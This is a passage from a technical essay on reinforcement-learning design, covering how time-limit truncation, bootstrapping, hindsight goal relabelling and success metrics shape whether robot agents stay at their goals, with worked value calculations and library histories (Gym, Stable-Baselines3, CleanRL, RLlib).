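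Soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions could also keep an agent moving after it reaches the target. The agent can earn this bonus by varying its torques, and it loses no contact reward as long as the fingertip stays inside the target. Vasan and colleagues didn't test this explanation or the one about the scale of values.

Rewarding closeness has a similar weakness with simulated human arms. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) includes a pointing task in which the hand must stay inside a sphere for a required time. Agents trained only on distance often hovered near the edge of the sphere and did not stay inside long enough. Agents that also received a bonus for completing the task held a stable position, trembled less and succeeded at least 90 percent of the time.

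In a different task with several buttons, agents trained with only the bonus learned to press the green button reliably but mostly failed with the others. An agent can't learn from a reward it never reaches, and minimum-time training has the same limitation. Vasan and colleagues found that success depended on how often the untrained policy happened to reach the goal. In a task where the agent must swing a ball into a cup, random actions succeeded about 47 times in 20,000 steps when the environment was reset every 10 steps, and less than once on average when it was reset every 5,000.

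### Residual velocity and the choice of ending

Parakh and colleagues chose different endings for their two tasks because of residual velocity. In the pushing task, a robot moves a block across a table, and the episode ends as soon as the block crosses a line. In the reaching task, the episode runs for a fixed time even if the robot arrives early. They explain that a robot often still has some speed when it reaches the goal accurately, so it can't stop instantly. Continuing the episode encourages it to stay at the target instead of touching it briefly.

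The rewards match these endings. In the reaching task, the agent receives a reward of 1 on every step near the goal, along with penalties for distance and high joint accelerations. In the pushing task, it receives a single reward of 1 for getting the block across. The tests match as well, because the reaching score averages over time and the pushing score counts successes. Parakh and colleagues didn't train the reaching agents with an early ending for comparison, so their benchmark doesn't measure the effect of this design decision.

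Vasan and colleagues dealt with the same physical problem by keeping the episode ending but making its condition stricter. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte, 2025) uses a similar condition for a two-joint arm. The episode ends only when the fingertip is within 0.05 of the target and the joints' overall angular velocity is at most 2, so the arm can still be moving when the episode ends.

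A speed limit alone doesn't rule out slow drifting. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), in which robot arms move an object to commanded positions, requires the object to be within 2 centimetres of its goal and moving at less than 0.12 metres per second. At just under that speed, the object could cross the whole goal region in a third of a second, so it must also meet both conditions for 10 control steps in a row, or 25 if the command is to hold it.

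Some evidence beyond the two-joint arm suggests that a strict ending can produce longer stays than a reward for staying. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues compared their method, which treats the task as over once the agent has satisfied the goal for several steps in a row, with contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains agents to maximise time at the goal. Their agents spent two to eight times as long at the goal as the contrastive agents in locomotion tasks that required stability, and about as long in manipulation tasks. As with the arm, the ending was not the only difference. The two methods also use different loss functions, and Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a known weakness of contrastive losses.

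Where the trainer applies the speed requirement also matters. In *SCoCaT*, the docking-velocity limit that can make hovering worthwhile is 0.05 metres per second, and it applies from half a metre out. The spacecraft breaks this limit on every step of its approach, so the extra discount builds up before it arrives. Vasan and colleagues' arm can approach at any speed without penalty, but it must have almost stopped by the time the episode is to end.

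## Time limits recorded as real endings

Vasan and colleagues trained their contact agents in episodes of 1,000 steps, but an arm holding its target at step 1,000 could have continued. The learning program's record of that last step contains a state, an action, a reward and a flag for the end of the episode. A true termination can leave the same record, so the program may be unable to distinguish the two.

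A program that treats every end-of-episode flag as a true termination learns that no reward follows the last step. An agent that stays at its goal is still there when time runs out, so the false endings are concentrated at the goal.

### Two targets for the last step

Suppose a step earns reward r and leads to state s′. The table shows the target for the value estimate under two rules.

| Rule | True termination | Time-limit cut-off | Any other step |
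|---|---|---|---|
| Every ending counts as real | r | r | r + γV(s′) |
| Only true terminations count as real | r | r + γV(s′) | r + γV(s′) |

Pardo and colleagues call the second rule partial-episode bootstrapping and justify it by splitting the return at the time limit T. From time t, the return is the sum of the rewards up to T plus γᵀ⁻ᵗ times the value of the state reached at T, and the first rule omits the second term.

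If a goal gives a reward of 1 per step and the discount is 0.99, staying there forever has a value of 100. When a time limit cuts off an episode at the goal and is recorded as a real ending, the target for the last step is 1. When it is recorded as a cut-off, the target also includes the discounted value of the next state, so it is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, the same as for every other step at the goal.

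### How false endings lower the value of staying

Suppose episodes last 50 steps, and the agent arrives on step 10 at a goal that pays 1 per step and stays. It takes 40 more steps from the goal, and the last of them is a cut-off. Assume that the learner updates its estimates one step at a time, samples the recorded steps uniformly and has no clock in its input. If it treats the cut-off as real, its estimate for staying settles where

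V = 1 + 0.99 × (39/40) × V, which gives V = 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.975), or about 29.

Suppose the agent can collect a one-off reward of 50 one action away from the goal, and taking it really ends the task. Staying at the goal is worth 100, so the agent should ignore the reward. But if it estimates the value of staying at 29, it leaves the goal and takes the 50.

The figure of 29 is also wrong for a task that really does last 50 steps. When the agent arrives at the goal, the 40 remaining rewards are worth 33 after discounting, and this value falls to 1 by the last step. The average over the 40 steps is about 18. The learner's estimate is higher because, without a clock, it gives every step at the goal a 1 in 40 chance of being the last, which implies an average of 40 more steps however long the agent has been there.

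In general, if the agent takes n steps from the goal before the cut-off, V = 1/((1 − γ) + γ/n). In the next table, the agent still arrives at the goal on step 10, but the time limit varies.

| Time limit | Steps taken from the goal | Learned value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 40 | 28.8 |
| 109 | 99 | 50.0 |
| 200 | 190 | 65.7 |
| 1,000 | 990 | 90.9 |

Staying looks better than the reward of 50 only if the time limit exceeds 109 steps. At 1,000 steps, the error is less than a tenth of the true value. So even if the training code recorded time limits as real endings, this probably had little to do with how poorly Vasan and colleagues' contact agents held their target.

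Pardo and colleagues point out that the apparent chance of an ending depends on the agent's behaviour. In the starting state, that chance is 1/T if the agent stays there for the whole episode and zero if it always moves away at once. In the example, this could make the agent alternate between staying at the goal and leaving it during training. Once the agent starts leaving for the payment, it is no longer at the goal when the time runs out. If it still tries staying now and then, new data contain almost no endings at the goal, so the estimate for staying climbs towards 100. The agent then goes back to staying, and the cut-offs at the goal return.

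Many learners store past steps and reuse them for a long time, which makes this problem worse. Pardo and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a maze of square cells, with a limit of 200 steps. They first reproduced other researchers' finding that learning deteriorated quickly as the store grew. When they then bootstrapped at the cut-offs, the agent learned much faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference.

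### Putting a clock in the input

When a task has a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the time limit as a true termination and including the remaining time in the agent's input. A position with 40 steps left and the same position with 1 step left are then different states, each with its own value.

They illustrate this with the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. The jump earns a reward of 1, but every further step in the trap gives a reward of −1, and the agent can't leave. If the episode lasts T steps, the best policy is to wait for T − 1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent can learn this if it has a clock, but without one its best policy when T is more than 1 is never to jump.

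A clock also lets an agent vary how much risk it takes. In another task from the same paper, a car is stuck behind a slow queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking succeeds 80 percent of the time but causes a crash 10 percent of the time. An agent with a clock learned to choose between the two based on the time left and the distance to the exit, while agents without one could only learn a fixed mixture of the two for each position.

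The two remedies can lead to opposite behaviour at a goal. In the 50-step example with the reward of 50 for leaving, an agent with a clock does best by staying for 39 steps and leaving on the last step of the episode, which gives a discounted total of about 66 from arrival. Leaving at once gives 50, and staying to the end gives 33. An agent that bootstraps at the cut-off never leaves, because it expects a total of 100 from staying and leaving at any point would lower that total.

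Someone who wants the agent to stay at its goal indefinitely should therefore not rely on a clock. The clock would correct the conflicting targets, but it would also teach the agent to leave the goal just before each limit. After training, when the limit no longer applies, there is also no correct remaining time to give the agent.

A third remedy is to let episodes run longer. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) does this while collecting data for value estimates, so that the rewards missing after the cut-off are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount is 0.99, the missing rewards after m extra steps add at most 0.99ᵐ × 100 to the value estimate. Getting this below 1 takes 459 extra steps. A 50-step episode would have to last 509 steps, about ten times as long, whereas bootstrapping needs no extra steps.

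### Short limits and the choice between A and B

A short time limit can also change which goal state the agent should enter. In the A/B world, A is 2 steps away and B, which the agent can hold, is 5 steps away. With no ending and a discount of 0.9, a per-step goal reward favoured B.

If the episode ends after 5 steps and the ending counts as real, the agent collects one reward at B, worth 0.656, and A is the better choice at 0.9. With a limit of 6, a second reward at B raises the total to 1.25, making B the better choice. In both versions, the reward encourages the agent to spend as much time at the goal as possible, but a limit of 5 leaves no time to stay at B.

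Bootstrapping corrects this only if the learner has data about staying. With a limit of 6, the agent can take one step from B before the cut-off. The correct target for that step gives V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × V(B), so V(B) = 10, the value of staying forever. With a limit of 5 and the same starting state every time, the episode ends when the agent reaches B. No recorded step begins at B, so the estimate for B keeps its initial value. If that value was 0, the agent still goes to A.

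Pardo and colleagues mention this weakness. Bootstrapping needs reliable predictions for the states where episodes stop at the time limit, and an agent with little time may never explore the states beyond them. They suggest randomising the starting states. Starting some episodes at B would be enough here, even with a limit of 5.

### When a time limit makes leaving better

A time limit alone never makes it better to leave a goal than to stay. Suppose each step at the goal pays 1, no other step pays anything, and staying is free. With k steps left, an agent that stays collects k rewards of 1. No policy can collect more than that, whether k is 3 or 3,000. A limit can make leaving or bypassing a holdable goal worthwhile only if something else in the task competes with staying:

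- **Late arrival.** The later the agent arrives, the fewer rewards remain at the goal to outweigh a one-off payment elsewhere, or the cost of the journey.
- **Costly holding.** If the agent has to spend 5 units of effort on braking before it can hold the goal, braking doesn't pay with 5 or fewer steps left. A constant cost per step doesn't have this effect, because staying is then either worth its cost on every step or on none.
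- **A nearer state that the agent can't hold.** This is what makes the agent choose A with a limit of 5.

A learner's estimates can still be wrong even when the returns are right. In the 50-step example without the payment, the estimate for staying is 28.8. Stepping off the goal and straight back earns 0 and then 1. If no cut-off has yet fallen on either of those steps, the learner values this detour at 0.99 × (1 + 0.99 × 28.8), or about 29.2, which is slightly more than staying. If the steps off the goal are cut off as often as the steps that stay, the detour is worth only 28.5. The error is small and should correct itself, since an agent that keeps stepping on and off will meet cut-offs on both kinds of step.

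### What Pardo and colleagues tested

Pardo and colleagues compared the different treatments in a small gridworld with two goals. Reaching the top-right corner earns 50 and reaching the bottom-left earns 20. Each move costs 1, while staying in place is free. An episode ends when the agent reaches a goal or after 3 steps, and each one begins in a random cell. They trained three agents with a discount of 0.99:

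- The agent that treated the limit as real and had no clock always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.
- With a clock, the agent went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed where it was.
- The agent that bootstrapped at the limit always went for the goal worth 50.

The first agent's mistake is the same kind as the false endings in the 50-step example. A third of its moves that don't reach a goal are the last in their episode, so it counts only two-thirds of the value of the next cell. A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. Two moves from that goal, the learned value is about 31 when it should be 47.5, and four moves away it is 12 when it should be almost 45. A cell next to the smaller goal is worth 19, so an agent there goes to the smaller goal if the larger one is four moves away.

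The other main tests used simulated robots and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm. On 19 standard control tasks with a deadline, giving the agent the remaining time as an input significantly improved PPO's performance and stability. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, PPO with a clock learned a value that declines as time runs out. Without a clock, it learned a constant value, as the learner in the 50-step example does.

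One of these robots, called Hopper, has a single leg and earns reward for moving forward. With a limit of 300 steps and a clock, it learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the end, which gained some extra distance. It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. Pardo and colleagues compare the leap to a photo finish. As in the Last Moment problem, this is the right policy for a task that ends at the time limit.

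They then made the task indefinite and used time limits only for training. They trained agents on Hopper and a two-legged walker in episodes of 300 steps and tested them for up to a million steps. The agents that bootstrapped at the limit did much better than standard PPO, even when standard PPO trained on episodes of 1,000 steps. One Hopper agent kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours, which is thousands of times longer than its training episodes. The paper's introduction says those episodes were 200 steps long, while its description of the experiment says 300.

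In a third task, Infinite Cube Pusher, a ball pushes a cube to a target. The agent earns 1 when the cube touches the target, which then jumps to a new random position, so the task has no natural end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the one that treated the limit as a real ending, which had learned that episodes end soon after the first target and so had little reason to prepare for the second.

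None of these experiments measures whether an agent stays at a goal. The gridworld ends its episodes at the goals, Hopper has no goal position, and the cube's target moves as soon as the cube touches it. The million-step run comes closest. In it, an agent trained on short episodes keeps up a behaviour that is rewarded on every step. The effect should also occur at a goal with a per-step reward, because the same learning targets apply there, but this is an inference.

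*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) later supported the general finding with another algorithm, bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit in several walking and running tasks. The gains were clearest for a four-legged robot and a running "half-cheetah", which reach the time limit more often than robots that fall over early. Pardo and colleagues also list conditions under which the mistake does little harm, such as a limit so long that agents rarely reach it, or a low discount factor.

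### Separate flags for the two endings

For years, most learning code couldn't easily tell time limits from real endings. OpenAI Gym, the standard library of practice environments, returned a single flag called "done" for both. A separate field gave the cause, but many programmers didn't know about it. In July 2022, Gym's maintainers looked at the first four tutorials Google returned for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is a well-known learning algorithm). Only one handled the endings correctly, according to Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. That tutorial was for TensorFlow Agents, a Google library whose environments return a discount instead of a flag, much as White's formulation does.

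Version 0.26 of Gym replaced "done" with two flags, "terminated" and "truncated", and its successor Gymnasium kept them. The maintainers rejected designs that would have let old programs keep running, because those programs would have gone on ignoring the difference without an error message.

*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between termination and truncation with a car race of a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the car can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later. If it is a truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, which is slower but safer.

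Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for programmers, shows code for both value targets and uses the label "incorrect" for the one that treats every ending as real. It gives the same advice as Pardo and colleagues on tasks with a real deadline.

Training libraries corrected their handling of time limits at different times. Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of training algorithms, did so in July 2021 for algorithms that reuse old data, and in a later release for those that don't, such as PPO. In April 2023 its companion project, RL Baselines3 Zoo, stopped adding a time input to two families of robot-arm tasks because the store of past steps could now handle time limits.

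CleanRL, a library of deliberately simple implementations, kept recording time limits as real endings in PPO to stay faithful to the original algorithm. Josh00-Lu proposed a correction in *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, and several users reported large gains. One user's simulated quadrotor matched its Stable-Baselines3 performance only after the change. Another user saw limited improvement on standard robot tasks and more where cut-offs were frequent. The maintainer replied that the difference had not seemed to matter in his own comprehensive evaluation. These results are compatible because the size of the error depends on how often cut-offs occur and how much reward would have followed them.

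### The error in 2026

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it is standard practice for algorithms that reuse old data to bootstrap at time limits but not at true terminations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction the most consequential implementation detail in the field and says that most code written before 2022 ignores it.

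Separate flags haven't eliminated the mistake, because a library can still set the wrong one. In November 2023, sash-a (2023) reported in *Fix termination vs truncation mixup* that the multi-agent library Mava was treating both endings alike. In January 2026, MatthewCWeston (2026) reported in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* that the large-scale training library RLlib marked cut-off episodes as terminated when calculating PPO's value targets.

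A reviewer's test on the RLlib report shows the contradictory targets. The test environment counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount of 0.99. In a complete episode, the target at a count of 5 was 4.90, the discounted sum of the five remaining rewards. In an episode cut off just after that step, the target at the same count was 1.00. That target should have been 1 plus the estimated value of the next state.

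The program in this test cut the episode off because it had collected the 16 steps it needed for one round of training, not because the episode had reached the environment's time limit. This kind of error can therefore occur in every round, even in a task with no time limit. One RLlib user wrote that the bug seemed to affect performance massively and that training on complete episodes helped. The reviewer suspected a different part of the calculation, and the proposed correction was still pending in early February.

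*rl-triton* (2026), a library for fast training calculations, distinguishes true terminations, cut-offs and the edges of a collection window. After a cut-off, the environment resets, so the next state in the stored data usually belongs to a new episode. Using that state's value would credit the agent with rewards from the new episode, so the program has to supply the value of the old episode's final state separately. The CleanRL maintainer cited this extra computation as another reason for leaving his code unchanged.

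The opposite mistake is to bootstrap after a true termination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the target then includes made-up rewards from after the episode ends. Its sample code checks that the target equals the reward alone wherever a flag called "done" is set. That check is correct if the flag marks only true terminations. If a programmer also sets it at time limits, the check will pass code that wrongly treats them as terminations and fail code that correctly bootstraps there.

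Cut-offs can distort the evaluation of a finished policy too. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) estimates from recorded data how likely a robot is to complete a task. A robot that runs out of time while recovering from a slip looks like a failure, even if it might have succeeded with a few more seconds. To correct this, the method bootstraps from similar states in successful episodes. It was consistently the best of the methods compared at recognising successes and the worst at recognising failures. It misses failures because it also overestimates the chances of runs that were never going to succeed.

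### Choosing the flag for success

The trainer still has to decide which flag to set when the agent reaches its goal. The Farama Foundation's guide lists task success as an example of termination, which is right if reaching the goal completes the task. If the agent is supposed to stay there, resetting the environment on success interrupts the task, so the correct flag is "truncated".

Changing the flag isn't enough if every arrival triggers a reset. The target for arriving becomes 1 + γV(g), where g is the goal state, but no recorded step begins at g, which is the same gap as at B with a limit of 5. A neural network will still output a number for V(g), but that number won't be based on any data about staying at g.

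## Agents trained on relabelled goals

If the environment resets whenever the agent reaches its goal, the learner has no record of what the agent does there. Hindsight experience replay, a method for learning from failed runs, seems likely to help. After a run ends, it picks a place the agent reached and treats it as the goal, and the run usually continued past that place. But the agent often only passed through, and the method doesn't always use the later steps.

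### How hindsight experience replay works

If the reward improves only at the goal, the agent learns almost nothing until it gets there. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a row of bits. Every action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never find the right one. DQN, a standard learning algorithm, solved the task with at most 13 bits.

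A failed run still ends at some pattern, and the same actions would have succeeded if that pattern had been the target. The method uses this fact as follows:

1. The trainer picks a goal, and the agent pursues it until the episode ends.
2. The program stores every step of the run with that goal and the reward it earned.
3. For each step, the program also picks one or more substitute goals that the agent did reach, works out what the reward would have been, and stores the step again with each of them.
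4. The learner draws steps at random from everything in the store and updates its value estimates and policy.

The third step works because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do. A push that moved a box ten centimetres to the left would have done so whatever the goal was. With these relabelled goals, DQN solved rows of up to 50 bits.

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. In the simplest version of the method, every step gets the final state of its run as a relabelled goal. The best-performing version, "future", draws several goals for each step from states later in the run. With four or eight goals per step, it was the only version that solved the sliding task almost perfectly.

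In these tasks, the object reaches the goal when it is within a tolerance of a target position, whatever its speed. Each position that a puck passes through as it slides across the table can therefore be used as a goal, although the puck comes to rest only at the last one.

### What a relabelled arrival is worth

The reward for a step is 0 if the puck ends it inside the region around a relabelled goal and −1 if it ends it outside, and the discount is 0.98. If the program flags the puck's arrival in the region as a true termination, the target for that step is the reward alone, which is 0. The target is the same whether the puck stops there or passes through, so the learner learns nothing about the next step.

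Without the flag, the target is 0 + 0.98 × V(s′), which depends on what happens next:

| After the arrival | Value of the state reached | Target without the flag | Target with the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The puck stays for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It is outside for 10 steps, then returns for good | −9.15 | −8.96 | 0 |
| It never returns | −50 | −49 | 0 |

The value of −50 is the sum of −1 on every step forever, or −1/(1 − 0.98).

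The difference matters most in the sliding task, where the target is beyond the arm's reach and the arm can't correct the puck's path after hitting it. Flagging arrivals as endings favours a hard hit that soon sends the puck through the target, which is like going to A, over a gentle hit that brings it to rest there later, which is like going to B.

Andrychowicz and colleagues stored no flag for episode endings and applied the discount of 0.98 to every step, including the last one of an episode. The learner therefore bootstraps both when the agent reaches the goal and at the time limit. They also clipped the targets to lie between −50, the value of never returning to the goal, and 0, the value of staying there for good.

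One advantage of flagging arrivals is that their target is 0 from the start. Without the flag, the learner has to learn that staying at the goal has a value of 0. On a step that stays at the goal, the target is 0.98 times the current estimate, so the error shrinks by only 2 percent per update. An estimate that starts at −10 takes 114 updates to reach −1.

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) describe a slowness of this kind in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner computed its targets with a slowly changing copy of the value network, and early in training the speed of learning was often proportional to how frequently the program updated that copy.

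### Steps that leave the goal for good

To estimate the value of a state in the goal region, the learner needs examples of steps that begin there. Some should stay inside, with a reward of 0, and others should leave, with a reward of −1. It also needs steps that begin outside the region to learn whether the object comes back. All of these steps have to be labelled with the same goal.

The "future" version gives a step only those goals that the object reached later in the run. If the puck leaves a region for good, the step on which it left can't receive that region as a goal. The version that uses only the final state has the same limitation. With either version, every relabelled step comes from a run that went on to reach its new goal, and no relabelled run shows the outcome worth −50.

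The learner has to get this information from the steps stored with their original goals, which make up a fifth of the data when there are four relabelled goals per step. Many of these steps show a puck lying still in the wrong place, with a reward of −1 each time, so the learner comes to value such a state at −50. Steps in which a puck overshoots its real target show it leaving the goal.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried drawing goals from the whole run, including positions the puck had already passed. This added many more departures but did worse than "future" on the sliding task. The original goals probably supplied enough examples of overshooting, or the network generalised from the few it had. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

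The network also needs the object's velocity as an input. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave velocity to the value network but not to the policy, to make the policy easier to run on a real robot. The value network could therefore assign a lower value to a puck crossing the target than to one resting on it, even though both satisfied the goal.

Plappert and colleagues describe a related bias using a hypothetical example in which one action sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. If the program relabels the run's goal as the state where the agent landed, that action looks like a perfect way to reach it. They had not noticed harm from this bias in practice. Correcting for it by reweighting the data would probably make the learning updates far too noisy.

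Relabelling can also produce many examples of staying that teach the agent very little. Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that soft actor-critic with hindsight replay performed poorly when an arm had to push a puck to a target. Early in training, the arm usually doesn't touch the puck, so the puck ends where it started. The relabelled run is then at its goal throughout, and the agent learns nothing from it about moving the puck.

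### How the original Fetch tasks ended

In 2018, Plappert and colleagues at OpenAI released a set of tasks that became standard tests for goal-reaching agents. Four of them use a simulated Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm and a two-fingered gripper. The tasks are to move the gripper to a target, push a box, slide a puck, and pick up and place a box. The reward is 0 when the object, or the gripper in the first task, is within 5 centimetres of the target, and −1 otherwise.

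The episodes did not end when the agent reached the goal. According to a comment in the code of ALF, a training library, OpenAI's robotics environments always return "done" as false. Plappert and colleagues' training totals come to 50 steps per episode, or two seconds at 25 actions per second. The tasks therefore used the penalty version of a per-step goal reward, so an agent that pushed the box across the target and out again would go back to losing 1 per step.

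The maintained versions keep this design. According to Farama Foundation's *Push*, the robot has to keep the block at the target "for an indefinite period of time", so the episode never terminates. By default, it is truncated after 50 steps. Farama Foundation's *Reach* has the same requirement for the gripper's position. However, an agent trained with the default settings practises holding for less than two seconds at a time.

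ALF's code includes an option that changes the rewards from −1 and 0 to 0 and 1 and sets "done" to true as soon as the agent reaches the goal. The environment's physics stay the same, but the agent is now rewarded for first reaching the goal and has no reason to stop the box.

For their own arm tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues measured success at the end of the episode. The object had to be within 7 centimetres of the target for pushing and lifting, and within 20 centimetres for sliding. A puck that crossed the target and stopped well beyond it failed, as it should when the task is to bring the puck to rest at the target. Plappert and colleagues report success rates for the later Fetch tasks but don't say at which step they measured success.

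In the bit-flipping task, reaching the target pattern at any step counted as success. That suits the task because every action flips a bit, so the agent can't stay at any pattern. After reaching the goal, the best it can do is flip a bit and flip it back, which puts it at the goal on every second step. The value of being at the goal is then about −25, halfway between the value if the agent could stay and the value if it never returned.

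Measuring success on the last step would also have made about half the problems impossible. Each flip changes the number of wrong bits by one, so an agent that starts with an odd number of wrong bits can match the pattern only after an odd number of flips. Each episode had as many steps as the row had bits, so with a row of 40 bits, such an agent could not match the pattern on the last step.

### Relabelling the ending as well

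If a task does end at its goal, the program has to update the end-of-episode flag along with the reward when it relabels a step. Suppose an agent reaches its original goal, the episode ends, and the program stores the last step again with a different goal that is far from the agent. The reward for that step is now −1. If the old flag stays in place, the target is also −1, although the correct target could be as low as −50. Reaching the original goal would then appear to end the penalties for missing any other goal.

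The opposite mistake happens when a relabelled goal lies in the middle of a run. Reaching a goal then has two different targets, because the original arrival carries the terminal flag and gets a target of 0, while the relabelled arrival has no flag and its target includes the value of the next state.

Plappert and colleagues' interface let programs recompute only the reward for a new goal, which was enough as long as no episode ended at a goal. The later interface in Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* also lets programs recompute the "terminated" and "truncated" flags. A trainer can therefore use hindsight replay whether or not episodes end at the goal, provided that the program recomputes the reward and both flags when it substitutes a goal.

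### Contrastive learning and time at the goal

Contrastive reinforcement learning also trains on goals taken from later in a run, but without rewards or bootstrapping. Its value for a goal is the discounted share of the future that the agent spends at that goal. This equals the probability that the agent is there after a random number of steps, where the chance of continuing for another step is the discount, γ. With γ = 0.99, the number of steps averages about 100.

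In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' version, the learner estimates this probability by solving a matching problem. For each recorded state and action, the program draws a later state from the same run, choosing states closer in time more often. The network is trained to match each of the 256 state-action pairs in a batch with its later state. One part of the network turns the state and action into a point, another does the same for the goal, and a shorter distance between the two points means a better match.

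This training needs no terminal flag. A place where the agent stayed for hundreds of steps in a run comes up as a correct answer far more often than one it merely crossed. Once the agent leaves a place for good, that place stops being a correct answer for the rest of the run, but similar places from other runs still appear among the wrong answers. These wrong answers supply some of the information that "future" relabelling leaves out.

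The policy then learns to choose the actions that best match a goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained it only on goals taken from later in the same run. The original contrastive method used random goals for this step, but these made performance worse in their tests.

### Reaching a goal once and staying there

The contrastive objective rewards staying at the goal, so an agent that maximised it would stop at any goal where it could stay. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' benchmark, JaxGCRL, lets us check whether trained agents do this. Over 1,000-step episodes, its success rate counts the episodes in which the agent reached the goal at least once, and its "time near goal" measures how long the agent stayed close to the goal.

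When Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained larger networks, with four layers of 1,024 units, on more data, the agents reached their goals in more of the episodes but still couldn't stay there. On seven tasks, even the best agent spent less than half of the episode at the goal.

The figure could be this low for reasons other than failing to stay. In one of the larger mazes and in a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball, the success rate was around 40 percent. If the average includes failed episodes, time at the goal couldn't exceed about 40 percent in these tasks, even if every successful agent reached the goal immediately and stayed. Travel to the goal also takes up part of the episode.

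Recordings give clearer evidence that the agents fail to stay at the goal. The humanoid robot flung itself at the goal and fell over as soon as it arrived. The robot with the ball struggled to recover after pushing the ball too far. The humanoid's goal region is a sphere of radius 0.5, so a robot lying on the ground may be outside it even if it is directly below the target.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues saw the same lunge and fall in a humanoid trained to minimise its arrival time. Falling after arrival carried no penalty under that objective. A contrastive agent's objective rewards staying at the goal, so falling gives up most of the available value. Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agent fell anyway, and they conclude that it was not effectively optimising its own objective.

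The training data may explain part of this failure. When a humanoid stands still anywhere, it produces examples of holding a position, because the program can relabel that position as a goal. But during training the humanoid is always sent to a target 1 to 5 metres away. If it spends most of each run moving or falling, the data contains few examples of it stopping and staying upright. Bortkiewicz and colleagues did not test this explanation.

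A small change to the network's scoring formula also affected how long agents stayed near the goal. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compared five ways of scoring the match between a state-action pair and a goal. Agents spent much more time near the goal with straight-line distance than with the other methods. Squaring that distance made performance worse, especially on time near the goal. The results varied widely between runs, and straight-line distance worked poorly for pushing a puck.

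These differences would be easy to miss in a table of success rates. JaxGCRL counts an episode as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any step, so a humanoid that touches the goal and then falls over gets full credit. The same humanoid would fail a test like Andrychowicz and colleagues' from 2017, which looks at the end of the episode. JaxGCRL scores its hindsight-replay baselines at any step too, so their success rates aren't comparable with the 2017 ones, even for a similar task.

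### Imitating relabelled runs

Goal-conditioned supervised learning also removes the value estimate. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) describes it as imitation of relabelled runs. If an action was later followed by state g, the program treats that action as a good example of what to do when the goal is g and trains the policy to make it more likely.

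In a closely related method, the command also includes a horizon, the number of steps after which the agent should be at the goal. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyse a general form of this method in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*. The agent carries out the command if it is at the goal at the horizon, regardless of where it was before or where it goes next.

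Suppose an agent is at B, where it can stay, and is told to be at B in two steps. It can stay for both steps, or step back and then return. If both sequences are equally common in the data, the policy learns to leave B on the first step half the time. Štrupl and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy when actions have predictable results, but this doesn't rule out leaving B, because both first actions are optimal for the command.

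A longer horizon can rule out A, because an agent that goes there is in the dead end by the time the program checks. But the agent can still wander and reach B at the last moment. To make it stay, the trainer could keep repeating the command to be at the goal in one step. Once the agent is at B, only staying satisfies that command. The policy would need examples of staying to learn this.

Zhang and colleagues add negative feedback to the method. Their program compares the last state of each run with the agent's original goal, and makes the actions in that run less likely if the two are far apart. The agent can then learn from failures that plain imitation ignores. But the program still judges each run only by its last state, so an agent that is just passing through the goal on the last step gets no negative feedback.

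## Robot manipulation: success at any moment or at the end

Zhang and colleagues' program scores each run by its last state, but tests of robot arms often count a run as a success if the robot satisfied the goal at any moment. A gripper that lifts a can and drops it two seconds later passes such a test but fails one that checks only the last state.

ManiSkill, a simulator in which robots grasp, push and place objects, records both results. ManiSkill's *Setup*, a page of its documentation, defines them as follows:

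- **Success once:** the task was successful at any point in the episode.
- **Success at end:** the task was successful at the final step of the episode.

The simulator's evaluation function checks whether the environment is currently in a success state, so its result can change from one step to the next.

### One policy, two scores

Suppose a trainer runs a policy 100 times. The object is at its target at some step in 90 of the runs and at the last step in 70. The policy scores 90 percent for success once and 70 percent for success at end.

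Success at end can't be the higher of the two, because a run that satisfies the goal at its last step has satisfied it at some step. The gap of 20 points is the share of runs in which the robot reached the goal but was outside it when the episode finished. Of the 90 runs that reached the goal, 78 percent finished there:

success at end = success once × share of successful runs that finish at the goal = 0.9 × 0.78 = 0.7

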